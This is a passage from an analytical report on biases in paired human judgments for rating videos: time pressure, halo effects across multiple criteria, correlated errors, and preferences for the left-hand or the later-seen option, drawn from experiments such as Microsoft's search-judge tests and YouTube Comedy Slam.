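That result suggests that an overall impression can be useful if people form it after judging the parts, so a video platform could keep its overall question and move it to the end. But Kahneman changed several things at once, including the interviewers' questions, and he compared the new interviews with earlier ones instead of randomly assigning recruits to one kind or the other. The predictions may have improved as much because the interviewers asked about facts as because of the order of the scores. Kahneman could also check the predictions against the officers' evaluations, while no comparable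 later event shows whether a video deserved to be recommended.

### Rushed and unrushed choices

The main experimental evidence that Tournesol's researchers cite for reflection is a study of prejudice. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people favour their own social group more when they choose quickly. In the first experiment, 981 people recruited online picked four films from a list of recommendations, knowing that they would get a link to watch one of their choices. Each recommendation carried a first name and an initial, as in "Amanda A. recommends". The researchers chose names that signalled race and gender and assigned them to films at random, so a preference for films recommended by one's own group could not be due to the films themselves.

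Time pressure was one of the two things the study varied. People in the rushed condition read that they had five minutes, which was not much for the task, and saw a timer that counted down in milliseconds. The others read that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty, and saw a timer that counted in minutes.

Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group, rather than the other group, recommended it (p < 0.01). Among unrushed participants, the gap was 1.4 points and marginally significant (p < 0.10). For comparison, people chose films recommended by the other group 17.8% of the time.

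The difference between the two conditions is less certain. If the p-value for the unrushed estimate is between 0.05 and 0.10, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.8 points. If the rushed estimate is about as precise, the difference of 1.7 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The pattern did not recur in a second experiment with 753 white men. Their estimated preference for their own group was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when not, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a preference of more than two points in either condition.

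The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films from a person's own group 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the other algorithm. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices had shown no clear preference. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over similar people and films, which removes random variation and makes a small group difference easier to detect. Ranking also turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places.

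They looked for the same pattern on Facebook. Users reported deliberating more when considering friend suggestions from People You May Know than when scrolling through the News Feed. In a sample of 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other friends' posts that the user was equally keen to see. Among the 436 who also went through their friend suggestions, the researchers detected no such difference in how the suggestions were ranked. A smaller study in India, which looked at religion instead of race, gave a similar result.

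Facebook's two systems differ in many other ways, so deliberation may not be the cause. The measures of preference also differed, since users said how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend.

The experiments varied the time limit, the instructions and the look of the clock, but not the number of criteria. Participants did not compare items in pairs either, although Hoang and colleagues cited the work in 2024 when suggesting that comparisons lead to more thoughtful judgments. The experiments lend some support to the second step of the mechanism, that less hurried choices can be less biased, but they do not show that extra questions make people less hurried. Nine more sliders might make a contributor who wants to finish hurry more.

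A planned trial may provide more data on time pressure. Its registration, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), has the same main title as the paper and describes two comparisons with 1,600 white men in each. The rushed group would have five minutes in one comparison and one minute in the other. The smallest difference the trial could detect between rushed and unrushed people was 2.1 percentage points, so a null result would not rule out an effect of 1.7 points, as in the first experiment. In July 2025 the registry still listed the trial as in development, without results.

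### Finding the thoughtful answers

Tournesol's researchers hoped to use the response times and slider movements that the platform recorded to find volitions among the answers they already had. A contributor who moves the slider to one end within two seconds has probably not thought much about the comparison. One who first moves it to the right and then settles on a slight preference for the left may have reconsidered.

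Neither signal is easy to interpret. Someone may answer quickly because they have already thought about both videos, or slowly because they were interrupted. Close pairs also tend to take longer than obvious ones, so sorting answers by response time partly sorts them by difficulty. An analyst would have to compare quick and slow answers on pairs of similar difficulty, preferably from the same person.

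If that worked, quick answers could help to correct slow ones. Agan and colleagues propose this for platforms that record several kinds of behaviour, some more automatic than others. As a simplified example, suppose that a sensational title adds 0.6 to a video's lead in quick answers and 0.2 in slow ones, on the log-odds scale. The analyst sees only the difference, 0.4. But if the analyst knows that this bias is three times as large in quick answers as in slow ones, the bias in slow answers must be half the difference, or 0.2, and the analyst can subtract it.

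The weak point is the ratio of three to one. Agan and colleagues suggest surveying users about how automatic each behaviour is, but a survey showing that people feel more careful during one behaviour than another doesn't measure how much less biased they are. If the ratio were two to one, the analyst would subtract 0.4 instead of 0.2.

The optional criteria offer another way to identify careful answers. Tournesol's dataset contains some judgments on the main criterion alone and others by contributors who considered all the criteria, and Hoang and colleagues (2024) think the second kind is likely to be more thoughtful. Building on work by Lechiakh and Maurer, they suggest that an algorithm could learn the systematic difference between the two, but they leave testing this to future research.

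The existing records alone can't be used to determine whether asking about extra criteria improves overall verdicts, because contributors choose when to answer those questions. Those who do may already be more careful, or may answer them mainly for videos they know well. Their overall verdicts could then be better than other people's even if the extra questions had no effect. To isolate the effect of the questions, the platform would have to choose at random which comparisons include the full set, and count the contributors who give up halfway.

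## The case that several criteria add errors of their own

Combining answers on several criteria helps most when each answer adds new information, and critics doubt that separate questions achieve this. By the end of the second video, a judge usually has a general impression of which was better, and that impression can shape every later answer. If it is wrong, the judge may repeat the same mistake on every criterion. The extra questions also take time that the judge could have spent on another pair.

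### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when one general impression influences the answers on separate criteria. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives one of his examples, in which a single judge rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those of leadership, 0.51 with those of physique and 0.64 with those of character. Intelligence has no obvious connection to physique, so the ratings probably also reflected how much the judge liked each cadet in general.

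Correlations like these can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *The Halo Effect*. They showed each of 118 psychology students one of two seven-minute video interviews with the same Belgian lecturer, who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was warm and said he encouraged class discussion, and in the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

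The students who saw the warm version liked him more, averaging 5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale. They also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent higher. About half of them found the accent appealing, while the great majority of the other group found it irritating. He might have smiled more in the warm version, so the researchers showed both recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent recordings could not rule out a change in his accent.

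The students did not notice that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. When the researchers asked 34 of them whether it had, most said no. The researchers asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less. The researchers had arranged nearly the opposite. When a judge says they assessed clarity separately, that is therefore weak evidence that they did.

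The experiment also weakens the argument that specific questions make judges rely on specific evidence, since the students had heard the accent themselves and still let their general impression affect how they rated it. But the two versions differed far more in warmth than two competent science presenters usually would, and the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste. The halo effect may be weaker when the question is about factual reliability, at least for judges who check the facts.

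### One impression, five answers

Suppose two videos are equally good, but a left-position effect gives the left one a lead of 0.2 in the judge's general impression. If that impression carries over fully into five criteria, the left video leads by 0.2 on each, or by 0.1 if only half carries over. The halo effect makes the five answers agree without enlarging the original bias, and an analyst may mistake that agreement for confirmation. A recency effect could spread in the same way if the video seen last leaves a stronger impression. Nisbett and Wilson varied neither screen position nor viewing order, so the idea that these biases spread across criteria is an inference from their result.

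Counterbalancing would still cancel most of the position effect, because swapping the videos reverses the lead on all five criteria. The more stubborn problem is that the analyst has less information than the number of answers suggests. If n answers all measure overall quality and their errors correlate at ρ, they carry as much information as this many independent answers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If one judge answers questions about five criteria and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the answers give as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent answers. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has a variance of 1, the average of five independent errors has a variance of 0.2, but the average of five errors correlated at 0.8 has a variance of 0.84. Adding more criteria at the same correlation barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/0.8,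 or 1.25. Five separate judges answering one question each would give about four times as much information as one judge answering all five, provided the separate judges' errors were independent.

An analyst who overlooks the correlation between each judge's answers will be too confident. Suppose 100 judges compare two equal videos on five criteria, and the left video gets 55% of the 500 answers. If the answers were independent, this share would be 2.2 standard errors above half, which many researchers would call significant. With a correlation of 0.8, the 500 answers carry only as much information as about 119 independent ones, and the share is only 1.1 standard errors above half.

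A halo can also defeat the proposed correction for the importance effect. In the earlier example, A led by one point on reliability and B by one point on clarity, and weighting the two answers equally removed A's unwarranted lead. Suppose A's reliability impresses the judge so much that B's reported lead on clarity shrinks to 0.6. Equal weights then give A a lead of (1 − 0.6)/2, or 0.2, exactly the bias the analyst was trying to remove.

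The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. Most criteria in Tournesol's early data correlated weakly, and answers that share large errors would normally correlate strongly. If the errors correlated at 0.2, five criteria would be worth about 2.8 independent answers, a useful gain.

### Judging criteria together or separately

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) measures how much answers change when judges see all the criteria at once. Crowd workers wrote 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for an imagined job application to an advertising agency. Other workers, recruited through the crowdsourcing marketplace Lancers, rated each text from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality.

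In the separate condition, workers rated one criterion per task and were paid $0.02 for each task. In the combined condition, they rated all five criteria per task, in shuffled order, and were paid $0.05. Each review received 100 separate and 74 combined ratings per criterion, and each profile received 100 of each. In all, 549 workers rated reviews and 589 rated profiles.

Average ratings hardly differed between the conditions, but workers who judged the criteria together gave more uniform answers. The average variance across one worker's ratings of the same text was 37% lower for reviews (0.338 compared with 0.538) and 28% lower for profiles (0.404 compared with 0.558).

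Some of this fall occurred because workers in the combined condition gave more 3s and 4s and fewer extreme ratings. This also reduced the variance of their ratings of different texts on the same criterion, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. If workers had only avoided extremes, the texts' average ratings should also have moved closer together, but the standard deviation of these averages rose slightly, from 0.850 to 0.905 for reviews and from 0.900 to 0.957 for profiles. This fits a halo effect, in which a worker who likes a text rates it higher on everything.

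Timing may also have contributed. Ito and Kashima released each separate task on a different day, so a worker whose strictness varied from day to day would have given more varied ratings even without a halo effect. This creates much the same problem for an analyst as a halo effect, because the worker's mood that day would influence all five answers given in one sitting. The paper is inconsistent about whether the combined tasks came before or after the separate ones, and many workers did both, so practice may also have affected the results.

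Ito and Kashima caution that judging criteria separately does not fully remove the influence of a general impression. A worker asked only about coherence can still answer from an overall liking for the text, or remember an earlier task about the same text. The difference between the conditions may therefore understate the halo effect. The workers rated single texts, so the effect could be larger or smaller when judges compare two videos.

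The researchers then tried to correct the combined ratings statistically. Their baseline model predicts a rating by adding four terms:

general quality of the text + its strength on the criterion + the worker's leniency + the usual level for the criterion

The model also allows the random error to vary by text, worker and criterion. A revised version gives each worker a personal impression of each text, centred on the text's general quality plus the worker's leniency. All five of the worker's ratings of that text share this impression, so the model can attribute five high ratings partly to one favourable reaction. The revised version also makes the amount of random error the same for all five criteria.

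To test the models, Ito and Kashima treated the average of the 100 separate ratings as the true quality and tried to recover it from the combined ratings of five to ten workers. For general quality on reviews, their results averaged over the six group sizes give a rank correlation with the true quality of 0.42 for the baseline and 0.64 for the model with both changes. On profiles, the averages are 0.71 and 0.74. Adding only the personal impression raised the correlation on reviews to 0.58, while making only the second change lowered it to 0.11.

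The full model was less successful on individual criteria. For profiles, it did worse than the baseline in 19 of 30 tests. The results were also erratic. The baseline's correlation for reviews fell from 0.64 with seven workers to 0.31 with ten, although more workers should normally help. Ito and Kashima did not compare their models with a plain average of the ratings, so these tests don't show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

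### Worse choices and unfinished answers

Asking more questions might make the overall verdict worse even if an analyst ignores the extra answers. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked some of 243 students to evaluate every attribute of several college courses before choosing between them. These students' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the other students' choices did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so the options seem more alike. The shift towards 3s and 4s in the crowd ratings fits this explanation.

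Analysing reasons had a similar effect. In a study of 49 students, those who analysed why they liked or disliked various strawberry jams agreed less with experts than those who did not. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the analysis drew attention to criteria that mattered less. These findings seem to conflict with the success of the eyes-closed score in Kahneman's army interviews. That score may have worked because his interviewers had first asked factual questions about traits relevant to military service. Criteria that are merely easy to discuss may not help in the same way.

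Whether extra questions are a good use of time depends on the length of the videos. Volunteers took about nine seconds per question in a web survey reported in *Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once* (Nosek, Sriram and Umansky, 2012). Suppose a judge needs ten seconds to watch two short AI-generated clips and ten seconds per answer. Comparing one pair on five criteria then takes a minute, which is long enough to compare three pairs on one question each. If the errors in the five answers are correlated at 0.8, those answers give only as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so comparing three pairs is the better use of the minute. For two twenty-minute lectures, four more questions add less than 2% to the time and about 19% to the information, so they are worth asking if the judge stays attentive.

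Many people do not answer every question, however. Nosek and colleagues put 17 questions about social attitudes on a single page for some of their volunteers. Among those who finished the study, only 68.0% answered all 17, and 18.1% answered none. Like most Tournesol contributors, these volunteers were unpaid and could skip questions. If people tend to skip the last criterion, the data on it will come mainly from the most patient judges.

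Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite earlier studies in which longer online surveys led more people to give up or answer "don't know", and in which people left more questions blank towards the end. But *Surely Shorter is Better* describes an Austrian experiment from 2021 in which cutting a questionnaire from about 50 minutes to 35 raised the response rate only slightly. A list of nine sliders is much shorter than either version, although a contributor may have to fill it in again for every pair.

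The answer format also matters. In *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*, paid crowd workers complained about large grids of answer buttons, which the paper calls "bubble hell", but they also found sliders and drop-down lists frustrating. Long grids can encourage people to give the same answer on every row. An analyst might easily mistake these matching answers for a halo effect, even though a bored judge who leaves every slider in the middle is not answering from a general impression.

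### Lawyers' comparisons and rubric scores

Critics of separate criteria can also cite *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had instructed the AI model to write each answer at one of three quality levels, so they knew the intended order. On some tasks, a lawyer compared the three answers in pairs and chose the better one each time. On others, the lawyer scored each answer with a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria that experts had written for that task.

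The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single answer took 4.73 minutes.

These correlations overstate how much individual lawyers differed. Lawyers making direct comparisons chose the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked the two answers correctly 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling many votes turns modest accuracy into a nearly perfect ranking. If 17 judges, about the average per pair in this study, vote independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right in about 93% of cases. Pooling helps rubrics only if the criteria, on average, reward better answers.

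Length explains much of the advantage. The answer intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the best ones and had lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. The best answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, it accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. Longer answers may contain more useful analysis, so preferring them need not be a bias. But lawyers who quickly choose the longer document may be relying on whatever stands out, a habit that separate criteria are supposed to correct.

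The rubrics seem to have failed because their criteria mostly didn't separate better answers from worse ones, rather than because of the halo effect. About three-quarters of the time, two answers of different intended quality received the same number of points on a criterion. When the points differed, the better answer received more only slightly more often than it received fewer. Between the best and weakest levels, the better answer received more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. A different set of criteria might have done better.

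*JudgmentBench* also contrasts comparing with scoring, rather than one criterion with several. The lawyers either compared two documents and gave one overall answer, or scored one document on a list of criteria. The study did not include Tournesol's method, in which contributors compare two videos on every criterion. That method may keep the advantages of comparison even though contributors answer more questions.

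### Reducing the shared error

Supporters of several criteria have three main replies. The simplest is to put each question on its own screen, so that judges do not see their other answers while answering it. Neuert, Roßmann and Silber (2023), in *Using Eye-Tracking Methodology to Study Grid Question Designs in Web Surveys*, found that people answering one question in a grid often looked at the questions around it. With separate screens, people paid more attention to the main question and the labels on the answer scale, but the researchers found no substantial overall differences in how deeply people processed the questions.

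Separate screens can also reduce skipping. When Nosek and colleagues showed their 17 questions one at a time, 79.2% of those who finished the study answered every question, compared with 68.0% when the questions shared a single page. The average number of missing answers fell from 2.23 to 1.09. About 14% of people dropped out in either format. The design included a button for declining to answer, so people had to skip each question deliberately.

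Evidence is mixed on whether separate screens make answers more independent. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a set of answers agrees. In a 2004 experiment by Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad, summarised by MeasuringU, alpha for eight questions about diet was 0.62 in a single grid and 0.51 on separate pages. These values correspond to average correlations of roughly 0.17 and 0.12. Nosek and colleagues found almost no difference, with alphas of 0.880 and 0.878. Revilla, Toninelli and Ochoa (2015), in *An experiment comparing grids and item-by-item formats in web surveys*, also found similar correlations in both formats, although splitting the grids reduced identical answers on smartphones. A judge who has already watched both videos can still carry a general impression from one screen to the next.

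Another remedy is to shuffle the criteria, so that the same one does not always come first and influence the rest, and the effects of fatigue are spread evenly. Shuffling does not remove the halo effect, since Ito and Kashima shuffled their criteria and still found more uniform ratings in the combined condition. Giving each criterion to a different judge would separate the errors more effectively, but at their rates it doubled the cost of five ratings of a text, from $0.05 to $0.10. The increase would be much greater with long videos, because five judges would have to watch them instead of one.

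Finally, an analyst can model the correlated errors, as Ito and Kashima did. For video comparisons, the model could add an impression term u to all five of a judge's answers about a pair. It would then treat the answers as partly redundant, which would correct the false confidence in the earlier example of 500 answers. But the analyst cannot tell from one judge's answers whether a video is better on all five criteria or merely made a good impression, since either would raise all five answers. Individual impressions average out over many judges, but if most judges like a charming presenter, the charm will still raise the video's scores for reliability.

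## How strong the preference for the left-hand video is

Among human judges, the measured preference for the left-hand option ranges from none to moderate. In two tests at Microsoft, the left option won roughly 50.5% and 55.5% of choices, and several other studies found no preference for either side. Most of this evidence concerns search results, images and written answers, and little of it comes from votes on videos.

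### Early taste tests

In a 1969 market research paper on paired product tests, Day studied the order in which people tasted two products, which is closer to viewing order than to screen position. According to Hunt (1993), in *Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater*, Day tested all 15 possible pairs of six experimental foods and found no order bias.

Day thought this might be because the foods he had chosen differed widely, whereas competing products in shops tend to be alike. He suggested that when people can hardly tell two products apart, something that would not otherwise matter, such as the novelty of the first one, may decide the choice. He then ran two tests with 85 people each. In one, the products differed obviously in texture and flavour, and order had no effect. In the other, the same product was served twice, and the answers leaned one way, but not significantly. With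 85 people, the standard error of a share is 5.4 percentage points, so even a 58–42 split could easily be due to chance.

A 1956 experiment by Mitchell, which Hunt also describes, supports the idea better. Mitchell used four pairs of whiskey samples, ranging from identical to very different. The preference for the first sample grew as the samples became more alike, from not significant for the most different pair to highly significant for the identical pair.

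*Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, published by the polling company Ipsos, lists Day's work among reports of order effects, which is hard to reconcile with 15 tests that found none. Taste tests can't show which side of a screen people prefer, but they do suggest looking for position effects in pairs that are hard to tell apart.

### Microsoft's search judges

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) measured side preference directly at Microsoft's Bing search engine. Judges saw two pages of search results for the same query side by side and said which they preferred.

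One test compared a page with a white background to the same page with a neon green background that made the text hard to read. Of 1,000 untrained judges, half saw the green page on the left and half saw it on the right. The green page won 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right, a difference of 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.8. Thomas and colleagues describe this as a relative benefit of 51%.

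The left page won 55.5% of the votes across both arrangements. Half the difference in log-odds between the two arrangements gives a position effect of b = 0.29, which would give the left page about 57% of the votes if the two pages were equally good.

Surprisingly many judges chose the green page. Some may have liked the colour. If instead every judge who looked properly chose the white page, then 53% of the judges must have chosen without regard to the pages, and 60% of those picked the left. The test would then have mostly measured the habits of careless judges, and b = 0.29 would be too high for attentive ones.

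The other test used about 5,000 pairs of result pages and judges experienced in the task. Each pair appeared five times in each arrangement, giving more than 50,000 judgments. Pages on the left gained about 2% (p = 0.03), which also seems to be a relative figure. If all the judgments were clear choices, the reported test statistic of 4.92 corresponds to a left share of about 50.5%, which is 2% more than the right share of 49.5%. A left share of 51% would have given a statistic of about 20. With a left share of 50.5%, the position effect is b = 0.02, less than a tenth of the effect in the first test.

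A p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence for such a large dataset. The uncertainty may be larger than this p-value suggests, because each judge contributes many answers, and answers from the same judge are not fully independent.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to the judges' experience. That is plausible, but the pages could also explain it, because the first test used one very unusual pair of pages and the second used thousands of pairs. Giving both groups the same pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

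They think a 2% bias doesn't matter when two pages differ radically, but does when engineers are testing a small change. The same would apply to video generators. Without counterbalancing, b = 0.02 could hide the advantage of a new version that unbiased judges would prefer 50.5% of the time.

### YouTube Comedy Slam

The largest known test with videos is YouTube Comedy Slam, an experiment that ran for a few months in 2011 and 2012. Visitors saw two videos and voted for the funnier one. The software placed the two videos left and right at random. *YouTube Comedy Slam Preference Data* (Shetty, 2012) describes a public dataset of roughly 1.7 million of these votes. Each line of the data lists the two videos and whether the left or right one won.

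Because each video is randomly placed on the left or right, the left video's share of wins directly measures the side effect, without any need to estimate the videos' scores. Suppose one video is funnier and would win 73% of the votes if side made no difference. The left video would then win 73% of the time when the funnier video is on the left and 27% of the time when it is on the right, which averages to 50%. The same is true of every other pair, however unequal the videos are. If the overall left share differs from 50% by more than chance would explain, side must have influenced the votes.

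The left share depends on the gap between the videos as well as on b. With b = 0.2, it is 55.0% in equal pairs but 50.9% when the true gap is three points. A left share of 51% could therefore come from a small bias on close pairs or a larger one on pairs with a large gap. The left share also includes any effect of viewing order, which cannot be separated out because the data do not record which video a visitor played first.

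With 1.7 million independent votes, the standard error of the share of votes for the left-hand video is 0.5 divided by the square root of 1,700,000, or about 0.04 percentage points. A lean as small as the one among Microsoft's experienced judges would be about 13 standard errors from an even split.

The public files may contain fewer votes than that. According to Shetty, the training file holds the first 80% of the data, and Kaplan (2019) counted 912,969 votes in it. That implies about 1.14 million votes in total and a standard error of 0.05 points.

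The votes are not fully independent either. Shetty reported in *Quantifying comedy on YouTube* (2012) that more than 75,000 people had cast over 700,000 votes by February 2012, or about nine each. In the extreme case where each person cast nine votes, all for the same side, those nine votes would carry only as much information as one, and the standard error would triple to about 0.14 points. It would be larger if a few people cast most of the votes. The dataset does not identify voters, so an analyst cannot check for either pattern.

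Despite all this data, there seems to be no published figure for the share of votes that went to the left-hand video. Researchers have used the votes for other purposes. In *A Simple and Efficient Method to Handle Sparse Preference Data*, for example, Baluja (2016) developed a way to infer preferences between videos that nobody had compared directly. He describes the votes as noisy, usually contradictory and very unevenly spread across videos. None of these problems would move the left-hand share away from 50% if videos were assigned to sides at random.

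Anyone can find the figure by downloading the files and counting the lines that end in "left". The randomisation is worth checking at the same time. The most successful video in Kaplan's count won 33,653 times, so if sides were assigned at random, it should have appeared on the left between about 49.5% and 50.5% of the time.

### Evidence against a universal left preference

Some large and careful comparisons show almost no side preference. In Pavlichenko and Ustalov's face comparisons, people chose the left side 50.07% of the time, with a standard error of 0.1 points. Microsoft's larger test implies a higher share, 50.5%, but the two figures are less than two standard errors apart. Both are compatible with a left preference of a few tenths of a point, or with different preferences in different tasks.

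*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI-written text in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the two options swapped. On average, human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and people did not lean noticeably towards either option. Swapping the options would have reversed any verdict decided by side, so side decided at most a small minority of verdicts. A modest bias is still possible. If 5% of verdicts always went to the left and the rest split evenly, the left share would be 52.5%.

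In *PlaylistEval* (2026), people watched excerpts from long videos and chose between two written answers to a question about them. The answers appeared in random slots, and three people judged each of 152 pairs. Neither slot had an advantage, but people chose the answer that the researchers intended to be better 93.0% of the time, so most pairs were easy. With b = 0.2, people would have chosen the favoured slot only about 51.3% of the time, too small a bias to detect in 456 votes. Some of the AI judges in the same study did favour one slot, and the AI judge in *MEDit-Bench* (2026) tended to favour the video in position A, but these results cannot replace measurements of people.

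People sometimes lean towards the second option. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared AI-written answers and could not declare a tie. Their combined verdict favoured Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Most of this gap came from slight preferences, which went to Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and to Response 1 in 14.8%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer annotators read later may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger AI models may have written more of the second answers. Annotators also rated the helpfulness of each answer, and Response 2 came out ahead by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. This would be expected if the second answers were better, but annotators could see both answers when rating them, so order could have influenced the ratings too. Randomly assigning the order, as in Comedy Slam, would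 have separated the two explanations.

The results of *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025) are harder to interpret. Thirty paid reviewers living near the researchers' institute in Baltimore looked for Hubble Space Telescope photographs that resembled a reference image. The software arranged the candidates in random order, yet the reviewers favoured those placed closest to the reference. The reference was always at the left end of the row, so the closest candidate was also the furthest left, and the reviewers may have preferred either nearness to the reference or the left side. Putting the reference at the right end for half the reviewers would have separated these two explanations.

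The Hubble bias grew as the task became harder. Reviewers marked every similar image among 15 candidates in the first phase, chose the most similar of six in the second, and chose the most similar of three in the third. The candidates became more alike with each phase. About 3% of pages had a correct answer because they included a copy of the reference image. Reviewers found the copy 96.3% of the time in the first phase and 84.7% in the third, and their accuracy also depended on the copy's position. Day's idea would predict this increase in bias, but the number of candidates and the instructions also changed between phases.

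Some researchers remove judges with a side preference before analysing the votes. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), experts compare AI-generated videos in random positions, and the researchers discard all the judgments of anyone who shows a significant preference for the left or right. This protects the ranking from the strongest preferences but misses many mild ones. If a judge picks the left video 55% of the time, a test at the usual 5% level would detect this preference after 100 votes only about one time in seven. The share of votes for the left video among the remaining judges would also understate how common side preferences are.

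### Possible explanations

Position effects vary widely even outside paired comparisons. *Position effects in choice from simultaneous displays* reports that people tend to choose dishes at the beginning or end of a menu, but bottles in the middle of a supermarket shelf and answers in the middle of a multiple-choice list. *Location, Location, Location*, a survey of the same field, finds that an advantage for the middle is the most common pattern. Two videos have no middle, so a preference for the left one must have some other cause.

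Four explanations seem plausible, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Close pairs | Right-to-left readers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges look at the left video first, and the first look gives it an advantage | A larger shift than in clear pairs | Lean to the right |
| Judges play the left video first, and playing first gives it an advantage | A larger shift than in clear pairs | Lean to the right if they play the right video first |
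| The left button or the left end of the slider is easier to choose | About the same shift as in clear pairs, if the cause is careless clicking | Still lean to the left, unless the controls move |
| Judges who see no difference choose the left by default | Almost all of the shift | Lean to the right if their default is the side they read first |

Reading direction could explain why a bias would favor the left, but the studies above hardly test this. Microsoft's experienced judges were English speakers looking at English pages, and the Hubble reviewers all lived in Baltimore. A better test would show the same videos to English readers and to Arabic or Hebrew readers, with the controls in the same place for everyone. Mirroring the whole interface for one group would make it impossible to tell whether reading direction or button position caused a difference.

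Play order cannot explain Microsoft's results, because both pages of search results were on the screen at the same time. It remains a possible cause when people compare videos with sound. *WorldJen*, the test of video generators described earlier, largely rules it out by starting both clips together, so a left preference in its votes would have to come from something else, such as where judges look first. With 2,696 votes, the standard error of the share won by the left clip would be about one percentage point. That is small enough to detect a preference as large as the one in the green-page test, but not the half-point preference of Microsoft's experienced judges.

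The position of the controls matters for sliders as well as buttons. On Tournesol, the left end of the slider stands for the left video, so a habit of answering towards the left would look exactly like a preference for that video. Researchers have long suspected such a habit in ordinary rating scales. But MeasuringU's *Are people more likely to select response options* describes a 2019 study in which 546 IBM employees rated a piece of software on scales whose direction was randomized, and the direction had no effect. A researcher could test whether such a habit explains the preference for the left video by stacking the two buttons vertically while keeping the videos side by side.

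White and Peek suspect that their reviewers chose the nearest image when no candidate seemed better. Mitchell's whiskey results fit this explanation, and so do the slight preferences in Wang and colleagues' data, although there people would have been defaulting to the second answer. Defaulting explains when position matters, but reading direction or some other cause must determine which side benefits. If people do default this way, the bias should be smaller when judges can declare a tie. Tournesol contributors can do so by leaving the slider at zero, whereas *WorldJen* requires its annotators to pick a winner.

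Microsoft's green page is the main evidence against the idea that careful judges default to the left-hand side when unsure. One page was plainly harder to read, so few people who looked at both should have been unsure. Swapping the pages' sides still moved 11% of the votes, which is better explained by judges clicking without looking. In larger tests, researchers can tell the two apart by including pairs with an obvious winner. Careless clicking would shift the votes on those pairs about as much as on close ones, while a default would hardly affect them.

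Another useful check is to show the same clip on both sides, as Day did with food. Any consistent preference must then come from the arrangement, the viewing order or the controls. If the left clip wins 55% of the time, about 800 independent votes are enough to detect the bias four times out of five. If it wins 50.5% of the time, the same test needs about 78,000 votes, far more than most studies of video generators collect.

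## Whether the video seen last has an advantage

Viewing order could favor either video. The second is fresher in the judge's memory when they answer. The judge watches the first with no other video to compare it with, and can then use it as the standard for the second. Laboratory experiments have found biases toward both the first and the second item, mostly with sounds and images that last a few seconds or less. There is little evidence on videos that last minutes.

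### Primacy and recency

Psychologists first studied these effects in memory. *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making* (Bindas, Kontek and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1965 experiment by Jahnke in which people heard lists of words and recalled the first and last words more reliably than those in the middle. Delaying recall weakened the advantage of the last words and strengthened that of the first.

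The order of information can also affect judgments. In a 1946 experiment by Asch, people read a list of traits describing a man called Steve. Those whose list began with "smart" formed a better impression of him than those whose list had the same traits but began with "jealous". In 1959, Miller and Campbell had people act as jurors and found that either the earlier or the later arguments could have the advantage, depending on the delays. When the jurors waited a long time before deciding, order made no difference.

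With only two videos, any advantage for the first (primacy) counteracts any advantage for the last (recency). The votes show only the net effect, which is c in the earlier formulas.

Remembering a video well also doesn't mean liking it, since a judge who has just watched a muddled lecture will remember how muddled it was.

### The time-order error

When people compare two equal things one after the other, they often judge one of them to be greater. Gustav Fechner noticed this in 1860 with lifted weights. This "time-order error" is positive when people overestimate the first item and negative when they overestimate the second (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020, *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*). A recency effect in preferences is therefore a negative time-order error.

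In a 1967 experiment by Koh, people compared musical excerpts played six seconds apart. Hellström's *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference* reports that they preferred the second of two equally pleasant excerpts but the first of two equally unpleasant ones. A simple bonus for the most recent item cannot explain this, because it would help the second excerpt in both cases.

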